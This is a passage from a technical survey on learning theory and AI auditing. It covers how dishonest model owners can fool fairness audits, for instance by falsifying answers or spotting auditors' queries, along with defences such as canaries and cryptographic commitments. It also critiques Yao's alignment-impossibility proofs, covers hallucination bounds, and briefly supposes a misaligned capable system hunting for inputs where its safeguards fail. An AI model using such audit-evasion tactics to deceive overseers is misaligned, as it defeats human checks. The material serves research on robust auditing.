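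On COMPAS and AdultIncome, the settings that generalized best had relatively low capacity and left almost no uncertainty, so an honest company would probably choose a class that is easy to audit. But a dishonest one could choose a more manipulable class with little loss of accuracy. Within each family, the best test accuracy in the most manipulable class was less than 1% below the best overall, except for trees and linear models on StudentPerf. This is only the loss from declaring a class that is hard to audit. If the company later switches to a model with a large gap, that model may be much less accurate.

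Godinot and colleagues also write that Yan and Zhang had already observed high manipulability in models with a VC dimension above 1,600, but in Yan and Zhang's paper that number is a condition in a theorem about honest estimation. Under the theorem, some populations require at least about min(d, 1/ε²) queries, ignoring constants, to estimate the gap reliably to within ε, whatever the strategy. The proof requires 10/√d to be at most 1/4, so d must be at least 1,600. Nothing changes for audits at that value, because the random-sampling theorem applies to any population of d inputs that H shatters, whether d is 16 or 16,000.

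### Repeated and hidden queries

The theorem assumes that after the audit, the auditor rechecks only the original queries. If the auditor can instead send fresh random queries every month, and the owner can't distinguish them from ordinary traffic, about 3,000 queries are enough to estimate that month's gap to within five points, whatever the VC dimension.

Owners may be able to recognize an auditor's queries, though. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found.

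The paper studies an owner who falsifies answers during the audit and leaves the deployed model unchanged. Suppose the auditor tolerates a gap of 10 points, the true gap is 11, and the audit has 200 queries in each group. The owner can then pass by changing only two answers. The auditor can include canaries, queries whose true answers it already knows, for instance from using the service as an ordinary customer. If 20 of the 400 queries are canaries that the owner can't recognize, the chance that the owner changes the answer to at least one of them is only about 10%.

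The proposed protocol makes the owner label a much larger set of inputs before the auditor picks 400 of the answers. Private information retrieval, a cryptographic method, hides which answers the auditor reads, so the owner has to make the whole set look fair enough for an unknown sample to pass. If the monitor flags about half of the inputs, the gap in a random sample of this size typically varies by about five points. By a rough calculation, the owner must falsify about 5% of all answers to have a 95% chance of passing. Including 20 canaries would then expose the fraud about 64% of the time.

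Private knowledge about the correct answers can also help. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor compares the owner's answers with its own labelled dataset. This makes falsified answers easier to detect, as long as the owner doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows.

Some auditors may see even less than individual verdicts. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes queries that contain one input from each group and don't reveal the model's verdict on any single input, which makes the model harder for an auditor to copy. These queries can't improve on the random-sampling theorem, however, because their answers reveal less than individual verdicts and so can't rule out more of the class.

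### Binding the owner to one model

An auditor who receives the weights can run the model on any number of inputs without the owner seeing the inputs. This makes the estimate more precise, but the owner could still deploy a different model later.

The owner can prevent a switch by committing to one model and proving that the answers users receive come from it. One way to commit is to publish a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that in practice no other set of weights will match. Once the owner has done both, the version space contains only one function, and the auditor's task is the same as testing a finished monitor.

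Zero-knowledge proofs let an owner prove such claims without revealing the weights. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the owner commits to a model and the auditor holds a hash of each query and its answer. The owner later proves that the gap between the groups, measured over all these queries, is below an agreed threshold. The proof therefore covers the decisions that real users received, rather than a sample chosen by the auditor as in an ordinary audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues point out that cryptographic methods like this usually need the owner's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation. Secure hardware can also protect an audit, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

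Honest explanations from the owner can also narrow the version space. An auditor can identify a linear monitor from a single query if the owner also reveals the closest input that would receive the opposite verdict. That second input lies on the boundary, and the line from the first input to the second is perpendicular to the boundary, so the two inputs determine the whole monitor. Godinot and colleagues cite this result as a sign that faithful explanations could make audits stronger. They conclude that regulators should have more than query access or explore audits based on certificates.

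## Do capacity arguments prove that safe behaviour cannot be learned?

An auditor who can only make queries cannot succeed against a class that can produce every labelling. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a much stronger claim, arguing that no form of machine learning can make a highly capable system safe. The paper is a single-author preprint, and a computer-checked version of its main proofs was still in progress when it appeared. It studies policies, which are functions from inputs to outputs, and calls a policy perfectly safe if none of its outputs is harmful.

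### The assumption about flexibility

Yao assumes that a capable system has the property EXP(m) for some large m, meaning that it can produce every labelling of any m inputs. This is stronger than having a VC dimension of m, which requires only one such set of m inputs. The sine-wave monitors have infinite VC dimension but lack EXP(4), because none of them can flag the inputs 1, 2 and 4 while passing 3. To flag 1 and 2 and pass 3, θ must lie between π/3 and π/2, plus or minus full turns, which makes sin(4θ) negative, so the monitor also passes 4.

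The paper calls EXP(m) a minimal assumption, arguing that modern networks can memorize their training examples. The experiments with random labels support this for particular training sets, but not for every set of inputs. A language model that reads only the first 100,000 tokens of a text must give the same verdict on two texts that differ only after that point, so it does not satisfy even EXP(2).

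Part of the argument still holds under the weaker assumption that a class shatters the training inputs and the later ones together. In that case, no useful guarantee can cover every classifier in the class that fits the training labels, but training may still pick a good one.

### One safe policy among many

If only one of N possible policies is safe, the safe fraction is 1/N. Yao sets N to 2^(2ᵐ) for m inputs, but under the paper's own definition of EXP(m), N should be 2ᵐ, the number of ways to label m inputs. Yao's figure would be right if m were the number of bits in each input, since there would then be 2ᵐ inputs. For m = 10, the safe fraction is one in 1,024 by the definition and about one in 10³⁰⁸ by Yao's formula.

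Both fractions assume that exactly one policy is safe. If instead two of ten inputs are dangerous and either output is harmless on the other eight, then 256 of the 1,024 labellings are safe.

The larger problem is that a function can be rare and still be easy to find. The paper's example of a perfectly safe policy outputs 0 on every input. Suppose a linear monitor reads ten yes/no warning signs and outputs 1 when their weighted sum plus a constant is positive. Only one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for such inputs always outputs 0. But if coin tosses decide whether each of the ten weights and the constant is positive or negative, all eleven are negative in one of every 2,048 draws on average, and the monitor then always outputs 0. Training would find this rule more reliably than random draws, because it lowers the monitor's scores after each mistake on an example labelled 0.

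The same counting argument would make addition look unlearnable. There are 100 pairs of single digits and 19 possible sums, so there are about 10¹²⁸ ways to assign a sum to every pair, and only one is correct.

### Safe weights and zero volume

Yao also makes a geometric argument in the paper, claiming that the weight settings that make a ReLU network robustly safe have Lebesgue measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all settings. A line in a plane has measure zero, and a random point in the plane almost surely misses it.

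A network with a single ReLU unit is a counterexample. Let its input x range from 0 to 1, let its output be ReLU(wx + b), and call any positive output harmful. If we draw w and b uniformly at random from −1 to 1, the network is safe on every input in 37.5% of cases. In 35% of cases, it is safe on every input from −0.1 to 1.1.

The proof is meant to show that every safe network has unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it, but this is true only of networks that just meet the required safety margin. The margin changes continuously with the weights, as stated in the proof, so if a network has margin to spare, all sufficiently close networks are safe too.

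Yao extends the claim to policies with a small permitted error, but the proof mistakenly treats the policies that meet a loose error limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the reverse is true. The paper's own simulation also contradicts the result. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% safety threshold. If such policies had measure zero, a random sample would almost surely contain none.

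Whether a set has measure zero also depends on the measure. A computer can store only finitely many networks of a given size, so the set of all of them, safe and unsafe, has Lebesgue measure zero. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the measure that matters is the prior. Yao is right that no finite dataset can move training onto a set with a prior weight of zero, but developers choose the prior, and the one used to certify small adapters gives every storable adapter a positive weight. In the simulation, the policies below the threshold have a prior weight of 0.372%, so restricting the prior to them adds a penalty of only about 8 bits.

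The paper adds that a training path is one-dimensional and so will almost surely miss a very thin safe set. This may be true of paths chosen without regard to the set, but gradient descent follows a loss function. If the loss is the squared distance to a single point, gradient descent with small enough steps gets as close to that point as we like, wherever it starts, even though a point has measure zero.

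### Data on rare disasters

The claim about rare disasters is better supported. If a disaster has probability p per case, developers who sample real cases at random need more than 1/p cases to have a good chance of seeing the disaster. This matches the earlier calculation for rare harms.

But a learner doesn't always need examples of disasters to avoid them. The unanimous rule for the river-crossing puzzle learns only from correct solutions, yet it never accepts an illegal move, because the class contains the true rule.

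Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from high-impact systems, and calls that level of certainty statistically and physically impossible. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions per second would fail about once every 11.6 days. To show with 95% confidence that a finished system meets the limit, testers need about three billion random decisions without a failure, which this system makes in about 35 days. It is harder to judge all those decisions correctly and to ensure that later inputs come from the same distribution.

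### Safety on every input

The paper counts a system as safe only if it can't cause catastrophic harm on any possible input, and Yao proves that checking this is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables is also coNP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves every case of such a problem. The proof converts each formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast checker for all policies would also work for all formulas. EXP(m) isn't enough for this conversion, because a formula with m variables has 2ᵐ settings. However, neural networks can evaluate formulas, so the conclusion holds for them.

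This limits what can be verified, not what can be learned. A policy can be safe even if nobody can prove it, and a problem that is hard in general can have many easy cases. Developers can also choose designs they know how to check, such as the weighted sum at the end of a guardrail classifier. Yao lists restricting systems to verifiable designs as one of three ways forward.

The hardness result also covers a small permitted error, but for m-bit inputs the proof works only if that error is below 2⁻ᵐ. This threshold falls as inputs get longer, so the proof covers an error limit of one in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits. It does not support Yao's conclusion that this limit is out of reach for any sufficiently complex system. A computer can check all of the roughly 537 million 29-bit inputs, and for longer inputs, random tests can still bound the average error.

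Yao defends the worst-case standard by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals would search for inputs on which its safeguards fail. This argument is a good reason to want more than a low average error, and the results on reasoners that keep retrying against a checker support it. But it doesn't show that training can't produce a system that is safe on those inputs.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

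Even if a model has learned to respond safely, its developers may be unable to predict when it will fail. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue for this limit on prediction using mistake bounds from online learning. They represent each response as the set of tokens it contains, and treat the safe responses to restricted requests as a class. The model builds its response token by token, and makes a mistake whenever it misjudges whether a token belongs to the safest response. For the best possible learner, the number of mistakes is at most the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses.

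The VC dimension, d, can be hard to compute. For a complete table of the verdicts of 1,000 classifiers on 1,000 inputs, d is at most 9, but there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of nine inputs to check. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, studied algorithms that receive a class as such a table. They showed that, if certain logical problems take exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a factor slightly above 1, or the VC dimension to within a factor slightly below 2. Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, strengthened these results.

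Spelda and Stritecky's main result, which they call "safety symmetry", is that testers and attackers find it equally hard to predict how many mistakes a model will make. They argue that this holds when users can influence the model only through prompts and can ask whether a given token belongs to a given safe response, and when the model is able to produce the safest response. They think the symmetry could favour safety, because responsible developers can still test and repair the model while attackers can't plan a precise attack. It fails if attackers already know the safe responses or have poisoned the training data. They suggest preserving it by collecting people's preferences publicly and using them to generate a private set of safe responses.

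The hardness result doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it rules out only a fast algorithm that works for every class, and the safe responses of an actual model may form an easy class. A rough bound may also be good enough. If there are 1,000 safe responses, the best learner makes at most nine mistakes, as with the 1,000 verifiers. It's unclear how closely a language model resembles that learner, which is told after every prediction whether it was right. Developers who want to know how often a model responds unsafely can test it on a sample of requests instead.

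Although the VC dimension is hard to compute, attackers can still learn the safe responses. With 1,000 safe responses and 100,000 possible tokens, 100 million questions are enough to determine which tokens each response contains. An attacker who tries prompts until one works doesn't need to know the dimension.

As a demonstration, Spelda and Stritecky also asked GPT-4o what we can learn from the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension, and chose a sentence from the 2017 paper as the safe answer. When they only named the paper, GPT-4o gave a different but acceptable answer. When they attached the paper, GPT-4o and three other models began with the expected sentence. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer when the prompt included a false hint. These trials show that models tend to repeat a source they are given, but the trials don't test the complexity argument. The predicted "mistake bound" of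 13 was just the length of the expected sentence, whereas a Littlestone dimension of 13 would require at least 8,192 safe responses.

### Learning any computable rule

Infinite capacity doesn't make learning impossible. *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (Soloveichik, 2008) studies the class of all yes/no rules that a program can compute. Its VC dimension is infinite, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every rule and every distribution. Soloveichik therefore lets the learning algorithm determine when it has enough examples.

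The learner puts all possible programs in a list and tests them on the examples. Program number i passes if it classifies the first

(2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6))/ε

examples correctly. Programs further down the list face longer tests, so the probability that any program with an error above ε passes is less than δ in total. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the test has about 350 examples for the first program, 1,700 for the thousandth and 14,200 for program number 2¹⁰⁰.

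Some programs never finish, and no algorithm can always tell which ones. The learner therefore runs the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and returns the first one that passes. The correct rule is in the list, so the learner eventually stops.

However, no bound on the number of examples holds for every distribution, even if the bound may depend on the correct rule. For any computable learner, Soloveichik constructs a single rule such that, for any number of examples, some distribution makes the learner draw more than that number with a probability of up to about 88% at these values of ε and δ. The rule is a program that simulates the learner. It divides the inputs into blocks of every size, finds the labelling of each block most likely to make the learner draw more than a given number of examples, and uses that labelling. The bad distribution is uniform over one large block.

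This obstacle is computational, not statistical. If the learner could tell which programs finish on a given input, it could test the programs in order and would never go past the correct one. The position of that program in the list would then limit the number of examples the learner needs, whatever the distribution.

The method is impractical because Soloveichik ignores running time, and its guarantee covers only the average error on one distribution. But it shows that a class with infinite VC dimension can be learnable when the number of examples isn't fixed in advance.

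### Facts that follow no pattern

A narrower argument about capacity gives a firmer limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies hallucination using facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts. For N people, the class of possible birthday lists has VC dimension N. It shatters N claims if each is about a different person, but it can't shatter two claims that give the same person different birthdays, because both can't be true.

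Kalai and colleagues mention the VC dimension only to explain why facts such as birthdays are hard to learn. Their lower bound on the error rate instead uses the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. That share estimates how often a new question will be about a fact that never occurred in training, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in training, a base model (one trained only to match the distribution of its training text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

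The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones. For birthdays that were not in the training data, the classifier has no basis for telling true dates from false ones.

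The full bound subtracts terms that shrink as the training set grows. If the share is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower bound on the error rate is 7.7% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million. Calibration here means that the statements to which the model assigns high probability have the same total probability under the model as in the training distribution.

A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looks up answers in a correct database and otherwise says "I don't know" never states a falsehood. They argue that such errors persist after further training partly because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

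Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, extend Kalai and Vempala's argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, replacing calibration with a simpler quantity, the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. They prove that a model that produces such statements will, with high probability, produce some false ones, and that more training data alone doesn't prevent this. The proof assumes that true statements are rare and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Arithmetic violates the second assumption, because someone who has learned to add can tell that 4,817 + 2,306 is 7,123 and not 7,124 without having seen the sum before.

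The limit therefore applies to safety rules only to the extent that they are arbitrary. Yao claims that they are, and that legal statutes and cultural taboos contain more incompressible information than any feasible network can store. The paper gives no estimate of either quantity, and elsewhere it calls safety "a highly compressible concept". Some rules are arbitrary, such as a list of bank accounts to which an agent must not send money. If the account numbers follow no pattern, training on half of the list gives a monitor no information about the other half, however large the monitor is. But developers can let the monitor look up the full list.
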